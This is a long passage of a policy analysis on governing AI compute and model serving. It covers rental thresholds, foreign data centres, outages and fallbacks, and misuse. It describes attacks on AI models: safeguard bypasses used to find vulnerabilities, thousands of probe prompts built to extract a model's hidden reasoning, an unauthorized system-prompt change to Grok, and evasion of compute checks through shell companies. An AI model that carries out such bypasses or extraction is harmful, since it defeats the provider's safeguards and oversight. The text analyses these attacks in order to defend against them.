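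However, the signals have become harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many practice answers and learns from the good ones, so part of the training looks like serving. Power readings also can't show whether a model will be used to design medicines or weapons. These methods are good enough to decide which customers to question, but not to prove wrongdoing.

Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. Providers already need billing records and power readings to run their business, and keeping these is much less intrusive than reading a customer's code.

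### How a customer could hide a large job

A customer could set up several shell companies and rent a modest number of chips through each. The remote-access rule is vulnerable to this because it measures how much each data centre provides rather than the total a customer receives. Tencent could in theory spread the equivalent of its 15,000 B200s over 45 or more unconnected data centres, keeping each within the limit. If it then joined them over the internet for one training run, the sites might legally count as linked data centres, but no single operator would know.

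Training across 45 sites would be slow and awkward. Splitting a job into consecutive rentals from different providers is much easier. A developer could train for a week with one provider, save the model, move the files to another provider and continue. Ten rentals of 5 × 10²⁴ operations each add up to 5 × 10²⁵, but every provider would see a job below the European threshold.

A customer check should therefore depend on the size of the cluster rented at any one moment. Each of the ten rentals would still need thousands of chips, so every provider would have to ask who the customer was. Regulators could then compare the real owners' names across providers. Some bank customers in America similarly split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and the law makes this splitting an offence.

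Ownership checks depend on accurate company records. Under the November rule, a supplier must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. A refusal to answer is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule gives data centres a strong reason to ask customers who owns them, but a well-made shell company may still have a plausible answer. Host-country governments can help. Malaysia, for example, plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use.

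### Training-compute thresholds

Several laws use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need extra oversight. The number of operations in a run is commonly approximated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training a model that uses 200 billion weights for each token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

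| Rule | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US diffusion rule on exporting model weights | 10²⁶ operations | Rescinded in November 2026 |
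| US remote-access rule | 12 million TPP, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second | In force |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the figure for exported weights. The remote-access limit differs from the others because it restricts a cluster's speed, not the length of a job. Running at 40% of peak speed, a cluster at that limit would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

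In Europe, a developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In California, a developer must publish a report on each new model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

The Californian threshold already misses some of the models it was written for. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. California would still require a safety framework from Anthropic if one of its models passed the threshold, but the company could lawfully skip the report on a stronger model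 trained with less compute. A newer company that trained only efficient models might not be covered by the law at all.

Europe's lower threshold probably still covers the Claude models, but it won't always. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites research finding that the computing needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, well below even the European threshold.

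Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but they would then catch many harmless models from small companies and universities. Testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers know roughly how much computing a model will use when they book the cluster, so a compute threshold remains useful as an early warning, as long as regulators can also act on other evidence. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ if its abilities or reach justify it, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

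Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator that relied on those estimates would therefore often be wrong about which developers had exceeded a compute threshold. Cloud providers' records would give it much more reliable figures.

### Clusters on foreign soil

Companies build abroad mainly because they can start operating sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a major data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In the paper's financial model, a 100-megawatt American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay costs the site about $550 million, more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled.

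The UAE's advantage is small. In the model, a three-month delay costs about $178 million, so a two-month head start is worth perhaps $120 million, or a little over 1% of the site's value. If the Gulf war delays construction by six months and raises building and insurance costs, returns in the UAE fall 1.7% below those in the United States, and a longer war widens the gap to 7.8%. American projects could slow down too, since some states are considering moratoriums on new data centres. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model.

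Gulf governments also bring cheap energy and large investment funds. Egan adds that countries with American data centres may be less inclined to turn to China.

In return, the host country gets a valuable building within its borders. Brookings warns that the host's intelligence services may be able to reach the machines, and its courts may be able to order the company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host also gains leverage because a cluster is expensive to move. In a dispute over arms sales or oil, it could threaten to cut the power or hold up permits. The owner's government also has leverage because it can refuse to license replacement chips, but that takes effect slowly while the installed chips still work.

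The main Gulf project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The deal behind it would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a twelfth of Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of chips and invest in data centres in the United States. In November 2025, Washington allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

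These terms mostly address the risk of China getting the chips and do much less about the risk from the host itself. An American owner could reduce the risk from the host by keeping the server that holds the model's decryption keys in the United States. If relations with the host broke down, the owner could withhold the keys, and the accelerators abroad could no longer load the model after a restart. The host would still have the building and the chips, and could use them to run another model. Contract terms also can't protect a site from a drone attack, as happened to AWS in the Gulf.

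Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and supply less powerful computing to partners elsewhere, including, with safeguards, those in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry more about authoritarian hosts. They want democracies to pool power supplies, capital and industry, and to win projects by speeding up permits and grid connections instead of paying subsidies. In a paper setting out questions for later research, Brookings asks which kinds of work could safely go to which countries.

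Egan and the Carnegie writers disagree mainly about what happens if American companies stay out of the Gulf. Egan fears that China would take their place. That was a reasonable worry in July 2025, and it may be again, but Huawei can't yet make enough accelerators for China's own companies. The United States can therefore insist on strict terms for several years without losing the Gulf to a Chinese supplier.

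Brookings' question about kinds of work is the most useful of the three approaches, but the obvious answer, to train at home and serve abroad, is incomplete. A foreign site that serves a frontier model holds a copy of its weights, so the rule would protect only models still in training. It would be safer to serve the strongest models only from countries where the owner trusts the courts and the police, and to put older or smaller models in the Gulf. The owner would also have to check that nobody secretly used a large serving site for training. The host's power readings and the provider's records would both help with this.

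### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Tan expects cloud providers to bear most of the cost of vetting customers, which should be manageable for large rentals. At an assumed $2.50 an hour each, 750 H100s cost more than $16 million a year, so even a $50,000 background check would add only about 0.3%. Small customers wouldn't need one. The government's limited capacity is a more serious problem, because licensing offers no protection if officials don't have time to examine the licences. Tan cites findings by Congress's audit office that BIS is already stretched by its work on physical chips.

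Privacy is a stronger objection. A list of everyone who rents a large cluster, with dates and amounts, would reveal companies' plans and attract thieves. American surveillance law also lets the government collect foreigners' information from US cloud providers, so European customers have reason to worry about who could obtain the records. A sensible scheme would collect only the identities of the customer and its owners and the amount of computing rented, require a court order for anything more, and delete the records after a few years.

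Some people would rather let Chinese companies keep renting, because American intelligence can then watch them. This argument is weaker than it appears, since providers say they don't look at their customers' work, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies have less power to collect information there.

Cutting off cloud access risks losing business, particularly in Southeast Asia, where customers have reserved computing for five to seven years. Data centres there may buy Chinese chips once they can get them. China may also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025 when the United States extended export controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A government that cuts off access also loses the ability to use the threat of doing so as leverage.

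Licences with conditions would keep more of that leverage than a ban would. BIS could let a Chinese retailer or bank rent a fixed amount of computing from a named data centre. The provider would report how much the customer used, and BIS could withdraw permission if the customer started training frontier models. Until Congress settles whether BIS has the power to issue such licences, operators will be reluctant to sign long contracts that depend on them.

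## What depends on model serving and how to keep it running

Most organisations that rely on AI use an app or API to reach a model running on another company's accelerators, rather than renting a cluster themselves. If the service fails, the customer usually can't see why or fix it.

### Where a request can fail

When a nurse types a question into a hospital's AI assistant, the provider's software first checks who is asking and whether the account has used up its allowance. This stage can fail even when the model is working. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update stopped an internal service from fetching user data, and some people could not get into ChatGPT. Engineers removed the update, but a bug let an automatic process reinstall it, and login broke again (OpenAI, 2026). Usage limits can also go wrong. During a fault on 2 June, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rejected valid requests as if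 customers had sent too many (OpenAI, 2026).

A load balancer then chooses which servers get the request. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 14 July a mistaken change sent much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it.

The chosen server runs the serving software, also called an inference engine. The engine keeps intermediate results for each conversation in the accelerator's memory so it doesn't have to reprocess everything for each new word. That memory can run out, and long requests can time out. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents at Microsoft over three months of 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, and timeouts made up about 40% of those. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty servers and delays in getting accelerators, caused about 20% of the incidents.

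Another Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents. Part of the difference may come from how researchers sort incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues filed an incident with several causes under whichever one its summary mentioned first. More accelerators would prevent some failures, but probably not most.

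The model can also fail without an error message. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that the server can report success even when the model invents a fact or a voltage drop corrupts a calculation. A nurse would look elsewhere after an error message, but may act on a wrong dose that looks right.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Service | Length | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | 15 hours 24 minutes | An update cut GPU servers off from the network |
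| 2–3 June 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and API | 2 hours 15 minutes | A change overloaded shared internal systems |
| 14 July 2026 | ChatGPT on the web | 40 minutes | Traffic went to too few servers |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and API | 6 hours 42 minutes | A supplier's network maintenance went wrong |
| 25 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and API | 51 minutes, then 34 | An update broke login |
| 29 September 2026 | Claude apps and API | About 90 minutes | Chats failed, then sign-in |

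Even the longest of these outages was partial. In June 2025, errors peaked at about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests, according to OpenAI. Engineers had no quick way to reconnect the servers and had to reinstall software on many of them.

Safety systems can make an outage worse. OpenAI (2026) described an outage on 23 July 2026 in which service began to recover after three and a half hours. The network supplier's automatic defences against malicious floods of traffic then switched on and started dropping data, and full recovery took another three hours.

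In September's Claude outage, engineers fixed most existing chats within 36 minutes, but a second fault blocked sign-in. Anthropic asked signed-in users not to sign out (*Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API*, 2026). All services were back by 8:30 a.m. Pacific time, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today*.

Incident counts overstate downtime. *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), by the status-page tracker Pingoru, shows at least one open OpenAI incident during 60% of the hours in July. But the three July outages in the table lasted less than nine hours in total, or 1.2% of the month. Most other incidents were presumably small faults or reports left open after the service had recovered.

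Products built on a model can take longer to recover than the model does. Prepr, which makes software for managing websites, reported nearly 20 hours of disruption to its AI features in June 2025, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025). Prepr closed the notice about ten hours after OpenAI had fully recovered, possibly because nobody checked until the next morning.

### What slows down and what stops

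Software developers have probably become the most dependent large group. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley* reported that during a Claude outage on 24 February 2026, a start-up founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, and added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. The 90% figure isn't a measurement, but the two months suggest that he relied on AI to write his code. An outage slows programmers who still write code by hand, while those who leave agents running overnight lose the night's work. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* reported that a user complained of such a loss during an outage on 24 August that affected four Claude models at once.

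Note-taking is one of the most common uses of AI in hospitals. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that AI note-taking had saved its doctors nearly 15,800 hours over about 2.6 million visits, or about 22 seconds a visit. If the tool fails, doctors can type the notes themselves. An outage is more dangerous when an AI system decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first, because a delay of minutes can do harm. A hospital therefore needs a separate backup plan for each use.

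The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that three-quarters used AI. The firms rated 16% of their uses as highly important to the business, and only 2% made decisions with no human involvement. An outage then would mostly have slowed firms down. The survey probably understates today's dependence, because the use of AI agents has grown a good deal since.

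The US government has more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security, according to the American Security Project. More than half of agencies are adopting agents. These figures indicate how serious the decisions are, but not how soon harm would begin if the AI stopped. A benefits office could return to paper for a week if it still had enough trained staff, but a network would be at risk as soon as its intrusion detection system stopped.

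Armed forces depend on commercial models too, though little of the evidence is public. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the military six months to phase them out, which suggests that it could not switch quickly. Weapons may depend less on remote model serving than office work does. A drone that needed a distant data centre would be useless once the enemy jammed its radio link, so it has to carry its own model.

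An outage is most likely to stop work outright where an agent runs unattended and nobody nearby can take over. Staff who can do the work by hand give an organisation time before serious harm begins. If the organisation cuts those staff because the AI is reliable, each later outage will do more harm, even if outages become rarer.

### Why the other providers can't simply take over

Suppose four providers each have 100 units of capacity and run at 85% of it, so together they serve 340 units of demand. If one fails, the other three have only 15 spare units each, or 45 in total, to cover its 85 units of demand. They can absorb 53% of the failed provider's load. The remaining 40 units, about 12% of all demand, go unserved.

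With n equal providers that each use a share u of their capacity, the unserved share of demand after one fails is

1 − (n − 1) / (n × u),

or zero if that number is negative. Four providers could cover the loss completely if they ran at 75% or less. At 95%, about 21% of demand would go unserved. Unequal sizes make the problem worse when the largest provider fails. If it had 40% of all capacity and everyone ran at 85%, 29% of demand would go unserved.

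The shortage need not affect hospitals, however. If a tenth of demand is essential, the failed provider had 8.5 units of essential work, and its rivals have more than five times that much spare capacity. But the rivals don't know which requests are essential. Without an agreed order of priority, the spare capacity goes to whoever sends requests first or retries most often.

Retries can also disable the backup. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once and made the main provider fail. Their software resent rejected requests at fixed intervals, which kept the backup provider permanently over its usage limit. They solved the problem by making the software wait longer after each failure and adding some randomness to the wait, so that requests didn't all return together.

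They also tested whether the conversation carried over to the backup. It did in 99.2% of 750 switches when their software forwarded the whole conversation, and in almost none when the software sent only the latest message. Their employer, Metriqual, uses the forwarding method in its product, and the comparison overstates the method's advantage. Many apps already send the whole conversation with each request, so a router that passed the request on unchanged would also preserve it. The experiment does show that a carelessly designed system can lose the conversation while every monitor reports success. Forwarding the whole conversation also means the backup must reprocess all of it, which uses extra computing power when it is already scarce.

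The replacement model may behave differently. On average, measured differences are small:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved instructions tuned for one model to others, across 11 models, and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.
- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that advice drawn from a model's own past work improved its coding results by 3.5 points, and advice from another model by 1.3.
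- *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found differences of up to 3.3 points in how often agents complied when researchers changed the underlying model.

Such differences hardly matter for drafting emails, but for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, a 3-point change means dozens of extra mistakes, which may all fall on one kind of case. An organisation can only find this out by testing its own instructions on the backup in advance. A hospital also has to approve the backup for patient data beforehand, or switching to it in an emergency may break the law.

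A second model protects much less against wrong answers than against outages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one test, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so improving the models may not help.

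A standard formula shows what this does to a panel of models that check one another. If N models make errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies do little better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the same formula, the three together are worth about 1.2. Those were forecasting questions, and models may differ more on other work, but a hospital shouldn't count a second AI's agreement as a second opinion.

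### When a government stops the service

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

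The order was a response to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

American customers lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customer checks, usually seen as a burden on users, would have kept the service running for some of them, though not for foreigners.

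Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*), but that number covers all its models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt an essential service around it. Anthropic's older models kept working, and most customers could return to the ones they had used the previous week.

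The withdrawal was therefore a mild test. An order covering all of Anthropic's models, issued a year after customers had come to depend on them, would do far more damage. Buying the same model from a second cloud provider would not help, because the suspension also covered partner platforms such as AWS Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

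The US government also decided who got service back first. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. That priority was sensible for the United States, but it left out foreign hospitals and power companies. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers".

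Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often and sent them to the older Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested their software in June therefore had reason to retest it in July.

European politicians called for models and data centres of their own. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. More data centres alone would not solve this problem, because a European data centre running Fable 5 would also have had to switch it off. Europe would also need models that no foreign government can withdraw, and its leading developer, Mistral, still trails the American companies.

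Governments need a way to stop a dangerous model quickly. Anthropic supports such a power, provided the process is transparent and set out in law. When the danger isn't immediate, an order could give hospitals, utilities and similar users a few days to move to another model. The flaw would stay open a little longer, but only to customers whose identity the provider had checked.

### Comparing the fallbacks

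| Fallback | One model withdrawn | Provider's login fails | All American providers cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model from the same provider | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Same model through another cloud | Fails | Usually works | Fails |
| Another American provider | Works | Works | Fails |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own servers | Works | Works | Works |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and once a hospital has a copy, no supplier can switch it off. Eight accelerators at roughly $40,000 each would cost $320,000 for the chips alone. Renting eight around the clock at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $175,000 a year, so buying pays off after about two years if power and staff cost little. The local model will usually be weaker than the best commercial one, but it only has to do the few jobs that can't wait. Some buyers will also worry that many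 of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Reserved capacity at a second provider gives access to a better model and needs fewer technical staff. Until it is needed, providers could sell the reserve cheaply to customers who agree to give it up at short notice, such as companies processing old documents overnight. The US government already gives emergency officials similar priority when telephone lines are congested. The list of essential users should be short and public, since every company would like to be on it. On the earlier figures, a reserve of about 3% of each surviving provider's capacity would cover the failed provider's essential load.

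Failover tests are the cheapest remedy, and the others depend on them. OpenAI planned regular recovery drills after its 2025 outage, and after the July 2026 outage it promised to test more widely for the loss of a whole region. Customers should run drills too. A hospital could work without its main AI provider for one day each year, and would quickly learn which staff no longer knew the manual procedure. A drill should send the backup a realistic amount of traffic, because the retry problem that Pandey and Singh found appears only under load.

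Financial regulators already require some of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks and insurers keep a register of their technology suppliers and prepare exit plans for those that support important functions. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and inspect it. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply.

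The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, includes 19 companies. It covers the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude is therefore buying from a supervised supplier if it goes through AWS, but not if it uses Anthropic's own API.

Britain's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. It lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report major incidents. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

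In an event like the June withdrawal, DORA's exit plans would help much more than its supervision of suppliers, because a European inspector can't overrule an American export order. Exit plans also don't require regulators to guess which AI company will matter most next year. Other essential services could adopt the same duty to have an exit plan, and the test could be whether an organisation can keep its urgent work going without its main AI provider for three weeks, which is slightly longer than Fable 5 was unavailable.

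### Every backup is another copy to steal

Suppose each site that holds a model's weights is down 1% of the time, has a 1% chance each year of having them stolen, and can run the whole service alone. If the sites are independent, the results are as follows.

| Sites with the weights | Time with no service | Yearly chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88 hours a year | 1% |
| 2 | 53 minutes a year | 2% |
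| 3 | 32 seconds a year | 3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 9.6% |

The second site brings nearly all of the benefit, but each later site adds about as much theft risk as the second did. In reality, neither outages nor thefts are fully independent across sites. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMPUTE*, point out that sites which share a login system or network can all fail together, as the July outages showed. The number of sites may not matter to a thief who finds a flaw in software that every site runs.

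Large providers also face less of a conflict than the table suggests, because they already serve their models from many sites, and keeping spare accelerators there creates no new copy of the weights. The choice is harder when a backup has to be somewhere new, such as a second country after the drone strikes in the Gulf, or a customer's own building. Kakkad and colleagues, who work on a network for spreading AI requests across many owners' machines, acknowledge that protecting weights can conflict with sending them to hosts the developer doesn't trust.

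As with a cluster abroad, the provider can keep the backup copy of the weights encrypted and withhold the key until the main site fails. The server that holds the key must survive whatever disabled the main site, so it needs its own backup, which is another target. But a key is tiny and easy to lock inside special hardware, unlike two terabytes of weights that thousands of accelerators have to read.

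Providers can also run older models at more sites than new ones. The theft of last year's weights would do the developer less harm, and last year's model can still summarise a patient's record. Providers could then keep the newest model at a few well-guarded sites and switch users to the older one when those sites fail. However, the older model would need its own login and routing. The August outage affected Opus 4.8 along with three newer models, so customers who had chosen it as the fallback for one of those would have had trouble with both models.

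## Attacks on serving networks and misuse by their customers

Serving is the layer most open to misuse because it has to accept requests from strangers. A chip factory has a few large customers and a research cluster can restrict access to vetted staff, but a model service earns money by serving millions of people, many of whom have only just signed up. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against giving people easy access to their products.

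### Stolen keys, faulty software and altered models

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies it can use the model on the owner's account, and the owner can easily miss the theft because their own program keeps working. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that AI agents, API tokens and other machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1.

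Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. The criminals also stole a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Capping spending and making keys expire quickly would limit the damage from such thefts.

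Serving software can have flaws too. In August 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed three vulnerabilities in Nvidia's Triton, a widely used serving program. Combined, they could let an outsider take over a server without logging in, then steal the model, read customers' requests or change the answers. Nvidia issued a fix. That November, another firm, Oligo, found the same unsafe networking code in several serving programs because developers had copied it between projects. Oligo also reported that criminals were using Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, to take over clusters and mine cryptocurrency. More than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though not necessarily compromised. The best protection is to install updates promptly and keep these programs off the public internet.

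Tampering with a model is harder to notice than an outage because the model keeps answering. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation. A few lines of text, with no change to the weights, were enough to alter answers on a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

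A provider can also swap the whole model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's servers over ten days and presented Claude's replies as those of its own Kimi model. One customer, an engineer, unknowingly exposed working passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek reportedly also passed off Claude's replies as its own to some of its users. Anthropic is a competitor with a grievance, but it is well placed to know what reached its own servers. Its claims about who sent the requests are less certain because it has to infer that.

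Most misuse requires no break-in, since a customer can pay for access and ask the model for help. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that claimed to be fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these profiles sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so a filter that checked them one at a time had little to detect. In another case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. These are the most striking cases Anthropic found, so they show what customers can do but provide little evidence of how common such misuse is.

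### Distillation on an industrial scale

In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, including OpenAI's.

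The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but it did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo committed the government to share what it knew with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

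The memo set no penalties. The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would create a public list of attackers and allow the president to freeze their assets.

Antitrust law is a practical obstacle to the coordination the memo promised. Developers could find fraudulent networks faster by comparing suspicious accounts, but Just Security reports that they share little because they are unsure what competitors may lawfully tell one another. It recommends official guidance like that issued for cybersecurity in 2014. Such guidance would take few resources to produce, and there is no obvious reason to wait for the bill before issuing it.

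Much larger campaigns came to light after the memo. In September, Anthropic reported the following totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

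Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Two other companies found ways to get Claude's answers from people using it for their own purposes. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

Price is no barrier at this scale. Assuming an average of 1,000 output tokens per exchange and a price of $25 per million tokens, the answers in Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $3.8 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch.

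The distillers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers, because a student model learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic normally hides or summarises this reasoning. One company tried more than 12,000 different requests to find ones that revealed it, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

The US government has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US companies' models. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

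That claim about the core is harder to support than the claim that the campaigns took place. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so at least the dates are wrong. Just Security assessed the evidence in the spring and found that the public record did not show how much any one company depended on distillation.

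China's commerce ministry says the accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it isn't evidence against the fake accounts. Lawfare notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported such campaigns. The campaigns therefore almost certainly happened, but how much of China's progress they explain is still unclear.

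### Catching distillers without punishing everyone else

A single account in a distillation campaign may look normal, so developers search for links between accounts. They check whether accounts share IP addresses or payment details, and whether their prompts follow the same template. The joint advisory also suggests watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limit.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. The Hacker News describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting.

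Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones used for distillation, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones (the 10 million and both rates are invented). It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so about three in ten flagged accounts would be honest.

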